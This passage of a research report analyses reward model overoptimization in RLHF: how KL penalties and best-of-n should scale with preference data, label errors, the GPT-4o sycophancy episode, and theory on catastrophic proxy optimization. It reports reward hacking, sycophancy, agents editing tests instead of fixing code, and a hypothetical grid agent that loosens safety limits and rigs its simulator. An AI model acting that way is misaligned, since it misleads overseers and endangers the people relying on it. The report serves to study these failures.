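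This speedup applies only if the developer wants the penalty for its own sake. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) finds the same two regimes for tasks with many steps. The fast regime begins at about $H^3/\beta^2$ samples for each combination of situation and action, where $H$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. If the penalty is only a means of finding the policy with the highest reward, $\beta$ has to be about $\epsilon/H$ divided by the logarithm of the number of actions. That is too small for the fast regime, so $\beta$ again falls like one over the square root of the sample size.

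In Liu's setting, though, this rate is only an upper limit on $\beta$. The rewards are known exactly, the data cover every action, and only the environment's behavior is uncertain. Learning without a penalty takes about as many samples as learning with one, so the result gives no reason for restraint against a faulty proxy.

Zhao and colleagues do treat rewards as uncertain, and their method needs a first batch of about $D^2/\beta^2$ labels. $D$ bounds how much larger the reward model's error can be on any single response than on the reference policy's typical output. With $M$ labels in that batch, $\beta$ can therefore fall like $D/\sqrt M$. The label requirement also excludes the failure in the example above, where the reward model was right about nearly all the reference policy's output and completely wrong about two rare responses.

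The guaranteed rate is much slower under a weaker coverage condition. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a KL-penalized policy can use the plain reward estimates, with no extra caution, if the number of labels is at least proportional to $\tfrac1\beta e^{2/\beta}$. Ten times the data then lets $\beta$ fall from about 1/3 to 1/4. That many labels may not be necessary, so a smaller $\beta$ could still work.

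### The best number of candidates

For best-of-$n$, Huang and colleagues bound the regret by the sum of two terms. The first, roughly $C/n$, accounts for the chance that no draw is good enough. The second, $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, accounts for the chance that a bad draw has an inflated score. Ignoring logarithms, the sum is smallest when $n$ is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. If $\varepsilon^2$ falls like $1/M$, where $M$ is the amount of preference data, the best $n$ grows like $M^{1/3}$. Ten times the data then supports about 2.2 times as many candidates, or about 0.8 more nats of KL.

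The best $n$ grows slowly if the policy to be matched never makes any response more than $C_\infty$ times as likely as the reference policy does. For rewards between 0 and 1, about $C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)$ draws are then enough. If more data cuts $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.03, the best $n$ rises by only about half. This result differs from the rule of Aouad and colleagues because the developer here wants to match one fixed policy, while in the selection model every new batch of labels may contain a better response to aim for.

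*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer version of best-of-$n$ that picks one of the $n$ candidates at random but favors those with high scores. Its bound on regret implies that the developer should favor high scores as strongly as possible when the proxy is exact. When the proxy is imperfect, some intermediate strength is best for each $n$.

### Do the rates conflict?

The rules mostly agree when compared by how much more likely the optimized policy can make any single response, even though a penalty that falls by a factor of 3.2 and a budget that rises by a nat or two seem to conflict. For scores between 0 and 1, a response's probability can grow by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ under a KL penalty and roughly $1/\beta$ under a chi-squared penalty. Under best-of-$n$, the factor is at most $n$.

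| Source | What the developer adjusts | Change with ten times the data | Largest factor grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | KL budget, applied with best-of-$n$ | up 1.15 to 2.3 nats | $\sqrt M$ to $M$ |
| Huang, Zhan and colleagues | chi-squared penalty | divided by 3.2 | $\sqrt M$ |
| Wu and colleagues | KL penalty | $1/\beta$ up by about 1 | about $\sqrt M$ |
| Huang and colleagues | $n$ in best-of-$n$ | multiplied by 2.2 | $M^{1/3}$ |
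| Zhao and colleagues | KL penalty, strong coverage | divided by 3.2 | $e^{\sqrt M}$ |

In every row but the last, the factor grows like a power of $M$. The KL divergence can't exceed the logarithm of that factor, so it grows at most like $\log M$. We should expect this because a response that the reference policy produces once in a million draws almost never appears among 1,000 comparisons, so we can't use the labels to justify making it common. The last row is an exception only because, under its coverage condition, a reward model can score rare responses accurately from data on common ones.

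### What a fixed error does to each rule

The results of Huang, Zhan and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues assume that the model can represent the true reward, and that labels depend on that reward through the Bradley-Terry formula or a similar rule. In this report's terms, they assume no capacity error and no label error. Suppose instead that the mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2=v/M+\varepsilon_0^2$, where $\varepsilon_0^2$ is the part that more labels don't remove.

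For the chi-squared penalty, the best $\beta$ then stops falling at $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt C$. A developer who keeps lowering $\beta$ like $1/\sqrt M$ eventually makes the guarantee worse, because the last term of the bound grows like $\sqrt M$. The table uses $C=4$, $v=10$ and $\varepsilon_0^2=0.001$, and sets the bound's constants to 1. The regret columns include only the two terms that depend on $\beta$.

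| Comparisons $M$ | Best $\beta$ | Regret bound | $\beta$ if the developer ignores $\varepsilon_0$ | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.42 | 0.050 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.0016 | 0.65 |

If $\beta$ is a fixed part of the goal, as in the analysis by Zhao and colleagues, a fixed error causes a loss of about $\varepsilon_0^2/\beta$ no matter how many labels the developer collects. The loss grows only if the developer lowers $\beta$.

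The best-of-$n$ analysis needs no change because its $\varepsilon$ already includes any fixed error. A fixed error of $\varepsilon_0$ caps the best $n$ at about $(C/\varepsilon_0)^{2/3}$. A developer who ignores this cap and keeps raising $n$ in proportion to $M^{1/3}$ increases the error term by about 50% for every tenfold increase in data.

Normal errors unrelated to true reward put no cap on the KL budget, but errors that grow with distance do, and the $\log M$ rule has no term that would stop the budget at that cap. The budget grows so slowly under this rule, however, that overshooting does limited damage. Suppose such errors put the best budget at 8 nats, and a developer uses $K=\log(1+2pM)$ with $p=0.1$. The budget passes 8 nats at about 15,000 comparisons. At 1.5 million it reaches 12.6 nats, and on the best-of-$n$ curve of Gao and colleagues the policy still keeps about 93% of the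 best possible gain.

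## Which reward model errors survive more data and larger models?

A rule that loosens restraint as labels accumulate does lasting harm only if some reward model error remains despite the added data. Measuring how much remains requires real labels, because experiments with gold models omit one kind of error.

### What gold-model experiments can't show

In those experiments the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the proxies have sampling error and capacity error but no label error. Gao and colleagues name the lack of label error as the main limitation of their study. Real labelers sometimes pick an answer that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

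The omission matters more as reward models improve. A proxy that matched the gold model exactly would show no overoptimization in this setup, however far the policy moved. But the gold model is itself a reward model, and a policy optimized against it could still produce answers that people don't want.

Capacity error, by contrast, is deliberate. Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy because, as Coste and colleagues explain, this imitates human preferences that are too complex for a network of limited size. Researchers choose the size gap, so it doesn't measure how far real reward models fall short of people. Narrowing that gap probably accounts for much of the benefit of larger reward models in these experiments.

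With real labels, the same reduction in error would be a smaller share of the total. Suppose the errors are uncorrelated and a larger reward model cuts the variance of the capacity error from 0.40 to 0.10, while the variance of the sampling error stays at 0.10. In a gold-model experiment, the total variance then falls from 0.50 to 0.20, or by 60%. If real labels add label error with a variance of 0.25, the total falls from 0.75 to 0.45, or by 40%.

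A test can use human labels without exposing the errors in them. Lambert describes a test in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, then optimized a policy against one model and scored it with both. The two models had the same size and the same kind of labels, so a gap between their scores mostly reflects sampling error.

### What improved with 15 million votes

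Studies that test a reward model on several kinds of judgment are more informative. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net upvotes as the better one. They measured how the loss on other test sets changed as training data grew.

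| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting off-topic answers and planted errors | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Choosing the correct answer in coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following | No improvement | Slight improvement on two of six tests, worse on some hard ones | Improved on all six |
| Predicting the subjective preferences of people or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

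The middle row looks like capacity error, because the same votes helped a large model but not a small one. On the subjective tests, neither more votes nor increasing model size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters clearly helped.

Wang and colleagues suspect that what StackExchange voters reward conflicts with what the test raters like, and they looked for evidence in length and formatting. Early in training, the models favored longer answers more than the voters did. They correctly ranked 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. More data and larger models reduced this excess, so it was sampling or capacity error. The voters' own preference for longer answers is part of the labels, and more votes can't show how much of that preference the answers deserved.

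When Wang and colleagues adjusted the three subjective tests for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on two of them. More data still didn't help, which they leave as an open question.

They also used the models to pick the best of 256 responses, and the ideal amount of training depended on the grader. On Arena Hard, whose grading instructions call for concise answers, results improved until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which has no such instruction and tends to favor long answers, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 0.6 million pairs. The models had been learning to prefer shorter answers, which fits Arena Hard's grading but conflicts with Alpaca Eval's. A flat or falling score on a subjective test therefore shows that the reward model's labelers and the test's raters disagree, not that the model has necessarily become worse.

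### Biases from pretraining

Some errors are present before the reward model sees any preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama initially favor words about agency, such as acting and achieving, while those built on Gemma favor words about communion, such as love and belonging. Training on roughly 100,000 preference pairs closed most of the gap. In this respect the bias acts like a prior, whose influence fades with more data.

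In another group of reward models, a large gap remained after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a regularizer that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and the paper suggests this may also have preserved its biases. Restraining a reward model toward its pretrained weights keeps it from learning noise in the labels, but also preserves any errors in those weights. The experiments covered only two kinds of value and two families of base models.

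### Does size protect against planted flaws?

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed. For the legal and policy questions, two attorneys wrote or revised the sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each one to include a single flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, and law students checked the result. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer, so length was little help in telling them apart. The test also included general questions from an existing benchmark.

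The models ranked the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of 967 test pairs. The 20-billion-parameter model came third with 79.9%, behind models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. These models differ in training data as well as size, so their order doesn't isolate the effect of size. Comparing two models from the same family, InternLM2, comes closer to isolating it.

| Flaw | Sound answer preferred, 1.8 billion parameters | Sound answer preferred, 20 billion |
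|---|---|---|
| Fake or unsupported authority | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| Broken reasoning | 66.4% | 80.7% |
| Flattery or missing caveats | 63.3% | 82.9% |
| Off-topic answer | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| Polished but wrong | 79.3% | 88.1% |

The larger model did better on four kinds of flaw and worse on fake authority. Each model's average also hides weak spots. When the flaw was a missing caveat, the model with the best average preferred the sound answer only 63% of the time, while the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so 71% of the time. Nobody optimized a policy against these models, so the benchmark shows that faults exist but not how soon a policy would find them.

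### What wrong labels do

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in a set of 160,800 human comparisons, chosen at random, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the data.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy lost, percentage points | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
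| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

When 50% of the labels were reversed, they contained no information, but the scores still tended to rank answers by length. The ordinary correlation in that row of the table is low because the scores were all close to zero. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, was 0.39. Wu compares 0.39 with the 0.16 for clean labels, but these are different measures. The rise from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed is the fairer comparison.

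Accuracy falls slowly because random reversals mostly preserve the order of the scores. If a share $f$ of labels is reversed, a response that would have won with probability $P$ now wins with probability

$$P' = f + (1-2f)P$$

This probability stays above one half whenever $P$ does and $f$ is below 50%, but the lead shrinks. With 30% of labels reversed, a response that is one point ahead wins 59% of the time instead of 73%, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.37 under the Bradley-Terry formula. For close pairs, the lead is multiplied by $1-2f$, so it halves when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Wider leads halve at lower error rates. In Wu's experiments, the average lead halved with 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

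Randomly reversed labels shrink the better response's lead in score. More labels with the same reversal rate won't restore that lead, so the shrinkage is a systematic error. It doesn't call for extra restraint, because best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of the scores and a KL-penalized policy moves less when the scores shrink. The danger from random reversals is the sampling error they add when labels are few.

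Reversing labels in a pattern does more damage than reversing them at random. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads, it nearly destroyed the signal. The smaller model then disagreed with its clean version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% after the same number of random reversals. Real labelers are also most likely to be swayed by something irrelevant when a pair is close, and collecting more labels with the same pattern would make the model learn that pattern more firmly.

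Wu then used the reward models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The clean model's choices scored 0.335 points higher than a random pick, but this gain vanished for the model trained with half the labels reversed. Every proxy's own score still rose with the number of candidates. The clean model was also the judge, so any mistakes in the original human labels count as correct, as they do in a gold-model experiment.

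It is harder to say how often real labels are wrong. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 online workers chose between two answers and then justified their choice. In 200 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice in 91% of these trials. This suggests that many of their preferences were weak, but 91% isn't an error rate, because a labeling platform would still have recorded their first choice. Wu also cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People discovered the bug only by reading the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

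### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more sycophantic. Each change in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' clicks, had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.2 and raises the click-based reward by 0.5. If clicks have a weight of 20%, flattery changes the total by $0.8\times(-0.2)+0.2\times0.5=-0.06$, so training discourages it. At 40%, the change is +0.08, and training encourages it, though neither signal has become noisier or less accurate. More clicks would measure users' immediate approval more precisely, but that approval wasn't what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the matter,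 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the offline evaluations and the user trial looked good, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial couldn't serve as an independent check on the click data, since both recorded what users liked.

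OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

### Better labels

The strongest evidence that systematic error can fall comes from changing how people label data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them with people and language models. In a test on an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier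 open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

They also varied what the human annotators had to work with. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

| What annotators used | Gain, points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and other tools, under a strict protocol | 3.2 |

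The same annotators labeled a different but similar set of pairs in each condition. Before relabeling, models trained on those sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so only the last gain is clearly larger than those differences. Checking by language models alone added 0.1 points.

The checking process also found pairs whose labels seemed to be reversed. Adding these pairs with the labels flipped raised the best model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Some of the earlier failure to improve with more data was therefore due to the labels rather than to a limit on what reward models can learn.

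The new model was also less swayed by style. On a test in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was right 49% of the time and the new one 87%. Accuracy at predicting the choices of users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, rose from 62% to 77%. Accuracy on subjective judgments can therefore improve with data, even though the results from StackExchange votes were flat. However, the new labels may simply be closer to the tastes of Arena's users.

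*HARVE* included a 3-billion-parameter model from the new Skywork series. The model averaged 83% accuracy across 13 categories, but in two of them it still chose the flawed answer about a third of the time.

### Removing known faults

Developers can also target specific faults. Liu, Bo and colleagues fine-tuned their eight reward models on two mixtures of general comparisons and examples of each model's worst flaws. The better mixture raised accuracy on those flaws by about seven points on average.

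Their own method, which needs no further training, raised it by more than 20. A reward model's last layer multiplies each internal feature in $h$ by its weight in $w$ and adds up the results. The method finds the average change in $h$ when an answer is given a flaw that fools the model, then subtracts from $w$ the part that points in that direction. If $w=(2,1)$ and the flaw adds 1 to the second feature, the flaw raises the score by 1. Changing $w$ to $(2,0)$ removes the effect. Subtracting somewhat more than all of that part worked best.

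The edit does not change the rest of the network, so the internal features must already have distinguished many flawed answers from sound ones. A lack of capacity therefore did not cause the reward model's errors on those answers. But the examples for the edit and the test came from the same benchmark, so the test does not show whether a policy would find other flaws.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counseling chatbot against a reward model fitted to about 30,000 preferences from clinical psychologists. The chatbot's score on MindEval, a separate counseling benchmark, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39 by the end of training, while the reward kept rising. By then, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", and many ended with several questions in a row.

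The researchers had a list of 20 such habits and many responses that showed them. They built about 15,000 new pairs, in which the preferred response had none of the habits and the other had at least one, and retrained the reward model on the old and new pairs. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained against the new model again improved on MindEval and then got worse, mostly through habits that weren't on the list.

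The new pairs therefore seem to have corrected many of the faults they targeted without making the reward model safe to optimize. The experiment covered only one round in one task and used a benchmark in place of true quality, so it doesn't show that repeating the process indefinitely would fail. The preferred responses also had to score in the original reward model's top quarter, so the new data could pass on that model's other mistakes. Some of the new exploits may have come from sampling error that more labels from psychologists would remove.

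Correcting one fault can create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of response. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. One plausible reason is that caveats make answers longer. At the highest setting, a 20-token caveat lowered the reward by 1.6 points.

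Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have counted the correction as a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a real correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of those responses. They recommend examining what the newly optimized policy produces and tracking several traits at once. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence of this kind.

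### Fresh feedback

Baldo and colleagues did better by correcting the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent responses and could add a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to favor. A second model then checked every response for the listed habits. With this correction, the final MindEval score was 3.84 instead of 3.39. The method can only correct habits that have already appeared, and it depends on the language models' judgment of which habits are bad.

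New rounds of human comparisons serve a similar purpose. They reduced overoptimization in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, but that simulation contained no label error, so it couldn't test whether new rounds reduce that too. Labelers who enjoy flattery will probably reward it in every round unless they get better instructions, more time or a way to check the facts.

The floor on restraint is therefore fixed only if new data is of the same kind as the old. If, in the worked example, a third of the variance in the raters' shared bias comes from a preference for longer responses, a new labeling protocol that eliminates this preference lowers the floor on the per-sample penalty from 0.25 to 0.17.

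## Does safety that rests on restraint wear away with scale?

More labels of the same kind leave part of a proxy's error in place, but they also give developers a reason to relax restraint. Together these facts suggest an argument that safety erodes with scale:

1. As preference data accumulates, tuning favors less restraint.
2. Part of the proxy's error is systematic, so more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.
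3. The harm from systematic error grows as the policy moves further from the reference policy.
4. Developers tune restraint on measures that share the systematic error.
5. Therefore the restraint they choose falls below the best amount.

Derivations and experiments both support the first premise, though there are exceptions. Larger models, for example, can need a stronger fitting penalty if the data stay the same. Less restraint doesn't by itself mean less safety, however, because the optimal amount of restraint also falls as sampling error shrinks.

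There is also evidence that systematic error persists as long as the kind of label stays the same, although better labeling has reduced it. Larger reward models are more robust to optimization in gold-model experiments, which justifies relaxing restraint somewhat, but those experiments contain no label error.

The third premise holds for errors that grow with distance or give a few rare responses very high scores, but not for normally distributed errors unrelated to true reward.

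The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how developers tune. In the simple model used earlier, the true gain at distance $d$ is $\alpha d-(b+v/n)d^2$, where $b$ represents systematic error and $v/n$ sampling error. Suppose the developer picks $d$ with a measure that misses a share $s$ of $b$ because it has the same fault. The measured gain peaks at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\big((1-s)\,b+v/n\big)}$$

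which is too far whenever $s$ is above zero. With $\alpha=1$, $b=0.05$ and $v=100$ as before, the true gains are:

| Comparisons $n$ | Best gain | Measure shares a quarter of $b$ | Measure shares half | Measure shares all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 4,000 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 2.50 | −10 |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | 3.88 | 2.04 | −100 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 4.44 | 0 | Falls without limit |

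If the measure shares less than a third of the systematic error, more data always increases the true gain. If it shares more, the gain peaks when $v/n=(3s-1)b$ and then declines. A check that shares some of the proxy's faults can therefore still prevent most of the damage.

### What developers tune on

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, compared coefficients for the KL penalty by how people rated the resulting policies. It reports that the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02, and that both 0 and 2 gave poor results. If the raters had shared all of the reward model's errors, they should have preferred the policy trained with no penalty. They evidently noticed at least some of the damage those errors caused, though they wouldn't have noticed a fault they liked, such as flattery.

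*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot models, describes several layers of checks. Meta first compared candidate models using its latest reward models, which was inexpensive but subject to those reward models' errors. It also checked these scores against a second reward model, trained on public preference data, and saw no divergence. People then rated the major versions. The chatbot's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when judged by GPT-4 than by Meta's own reward model, as one would expect if the chatbot had learned some of that reward model's quirks.

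The fourth premise held for OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the user trial had the same bias as the click data. The premise therefore holds for some decisions but not others. A developer can avoid the conclusion by retuning restraint on trusted evaluations each time the reward model changes, if the trusted evaluators dislike the faults in question.

### How the KL penalty changed

Published KL coefficients have fallen since the early RLHF systems, but they are hard to compare because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. *Llama 2* rescaled its reward scores before subtracting the penalty. It used a coefficient of 0.01 for its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for its 34- and 70-billion-parameter models, and it stopped training early based on held-out prompts. *Baichuan 2* (2023), a report on a family of Chinese language models, lowered the coefficient from 0.2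 to 0.005 over 350 training iterations. The reward model stayed fixed during those iterations, so new preference data can't have been the reason for the reduction.

In 2025, some developers dropped the penalty when they trained models to reason. They usually used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A program checked whether each final answer was correct, so they didn't need a reward model.

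*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning may have to move far from where it started. Moving that far is safe because of a separate choice to replace the reward model with a rule that checks the answer. *DAPO* made that choice because policies tend to exploit reward models. Its other changes together raised the score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50, but it gives no separate figure for removing the penalty.

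Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain more fully why their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the penalty. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate. A rule that checks answers is equally accurate on all responses, so they see no need for this constraint. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference policy, and may improve performance.

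Later recipes vary. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a general-purpose model that learned reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. *GLM-5* (2026) describes another general-purpose model. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trains agents to use graphical interfaces, and *Euston* (2026) trains a small model to judge whether mathematical statements are true.

| Recipe | Source of the reward | KL penalty |
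|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Rules for reasoning and agent tasks, a language model with a rubric for general tasks | Kept, with a strength that varies by domain |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | Right-or-wrong verdicts from judge models or other evaluation systems | Removed |
| *GUI-Libra*, 7-billion-parameter models | A partly checkable reward | Compared 0 with 0.005 and favored the penalty |
| *Euston* | An exact match with "true" or "false" | 0.001 |

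*DeepSeek-V3.2* found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in areas such as mathematics. *GLM-5* removed the penalty to speed up improvement. TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, also has no penalty. Lambert reports that a small one made training collapses less severe but was left out of the final recipe because it lowered the reward.

The reasons these sources give for relaxing the penalty are better ways to check answers, lower cost, faster training and higher scores. None cites more preference data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to an argument about sampling error, since Mellum2's developers chose checkable rewards partly to avoid the noise of a trained reward model. But they did this by replacing the proxy, not by collecting more labels. The history of the penalty therefore isn't evidence that growing preference datasets led developers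 to relax it too far.

### Was dropping the penalty justified?

The case for dropping the penalty is strong when a mathematics problem has a known answer, because checking the answer involves no sampling error and is as reliable for unusual responses as for ordinary ones. Some systematic error can remain, since a response may reach the right number through bad reasoning.

The case is weaker when the policy can influence the check. An agent rewarded for passing software tests may edit the tests instead of fixing the software, as some have done. *GLM-5* also used judge models for some of its right-or-wrong verdicts, and a policy can learn to exploit a judge model's errors. In a later stage of training, the model's developers combined rules with two types of reward model because one type was easier to exploit and the other was noisier.

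Higher scores justify relaxing restraint only if they measure what developers want. *GUI-Libra* tested this by comparing offline scores, which grade an agent's individual steps, with its success at completing whole tasks online. The two agreed much more closely for models trained with a KL penalty than for models trained without one. Removing the penalty also made the agents' choices much less varied, which the paper interprets as overfitting. Relaxing restraint can therefore make the scores less reliable for judging whether the change helped.

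*Euston* handles the same risk by treating a test of general abilities as an essential part of the experiment, because its low coefficient lets the model move a long way. The test can reveal damage outside the task, but not errors in the true-or-false labels.

Many recipes without a KL penalty still limit each update. *DAPO*, for example, removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% per round of sampling. But these increases can compound, so the limit doesn't keep the policy near the reference policy. A token with a probability of 0.001 could become nearly certain after 28 such increases.

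These limits mainly keep training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), when models received a reward only at the end of a task, GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed and its error rose during training. The penalty that prevented this kept the policy close to the version that had produced the latest batch of responses, not to a fixed starting point. Lambert sees the same shift in training for long agent tasks, where the main danger is now drift from the policy that generated the data. A developer can therefore regularize heavily without guarding against a faulty proxy.

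### Capability and a fixed objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the strongest theoretical case for lasting restraint. They study an agent that knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

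Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. An uninformed policy, such as a robot controlled by an untrained network, will probably fall over and do little harm. A very capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward is far more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to what people want. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines' values and call anything below it catastrophic.

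Their example is a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. The proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less capable agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

The main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

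$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of true reward when an agent optimizes the best proxy that contains no information about people's wishes. Bern($x$) is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $x$.

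A simple case shows where the factor $1/p$ comes from. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and the outcomes fall into a million groups. The agent can reach only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. For the agent to end up safe half the time, the proxy has to favor a safe outcome in about half the groups. That takes at least 2.3 bits of information per group, or 2.3 million bits in total. A preference comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons. With a billion groups, the minimum is 2.3 billion.

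The theorem depends on two strong conditions. What the agent can achieve must be unrelated to what people want, and the true rewards of different outcomes must be independent and identically distributed. Under the second condition, learning that one blackout is bad provides no information about the next, but real preferences do generalize, which is why reward models are useful.

Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes grouped into cells, where every outcome in a cell has the same reward but different cells remain independent. The factor is then one over the chance of reaching a cell. They argue that this factor can be just as large, but they assume that the outcomes in a cell are all about equally attainable in any given environment. If a cell instead has 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, the agent can reach the cell 63% of the time,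 and the factor falls from 1,000 to 1.6.

The other factor may also be smaller than they suggest. They estimate that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes. Their formula gives a figure that large only if the true reward of unrelated outcomes is almost exactly zero nearly all the time. If that reward averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the threshold were 0.5, the factor would be only 2.3 bits. The formula is a lower bound, so the real requirement could be higher, but a small lower bound can't show that specifying a safe proxy is impractical.

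Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law, about a policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty that keeps it close to the best uninformed policies. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some penalty strength with which the agent does better than those policies, provided that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The improvement may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it for the proxy that a developer actually has or provide a way to find the right penalty.

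*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) revises the scale for measuring such failures. The upper reference point is now the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The lower one is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, which lacks the benefits of past and future human effort. In the paper's grid example, these values are about 7.8 and 0. An agent that achieves 7 has done harm, but it is only about a tenth of the way down to the lower point, while an agent that achieves 3.9 is halfway there.

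A policy that is overoptimized because restraint was relaxed too far falls short of the best possible policy, but it may still be better than having no system at all. The gold-model experiments measure gains and losses relative to a reference policy, so a drop in the gold score shows that developers went too far, but not that the result was catastrophic. The March theorem concerns only far more capable agents that pursue a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a trained model with fixed weights would behave like such an agent after deployment.

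### Restraint that doesn't depend on the proxy's data

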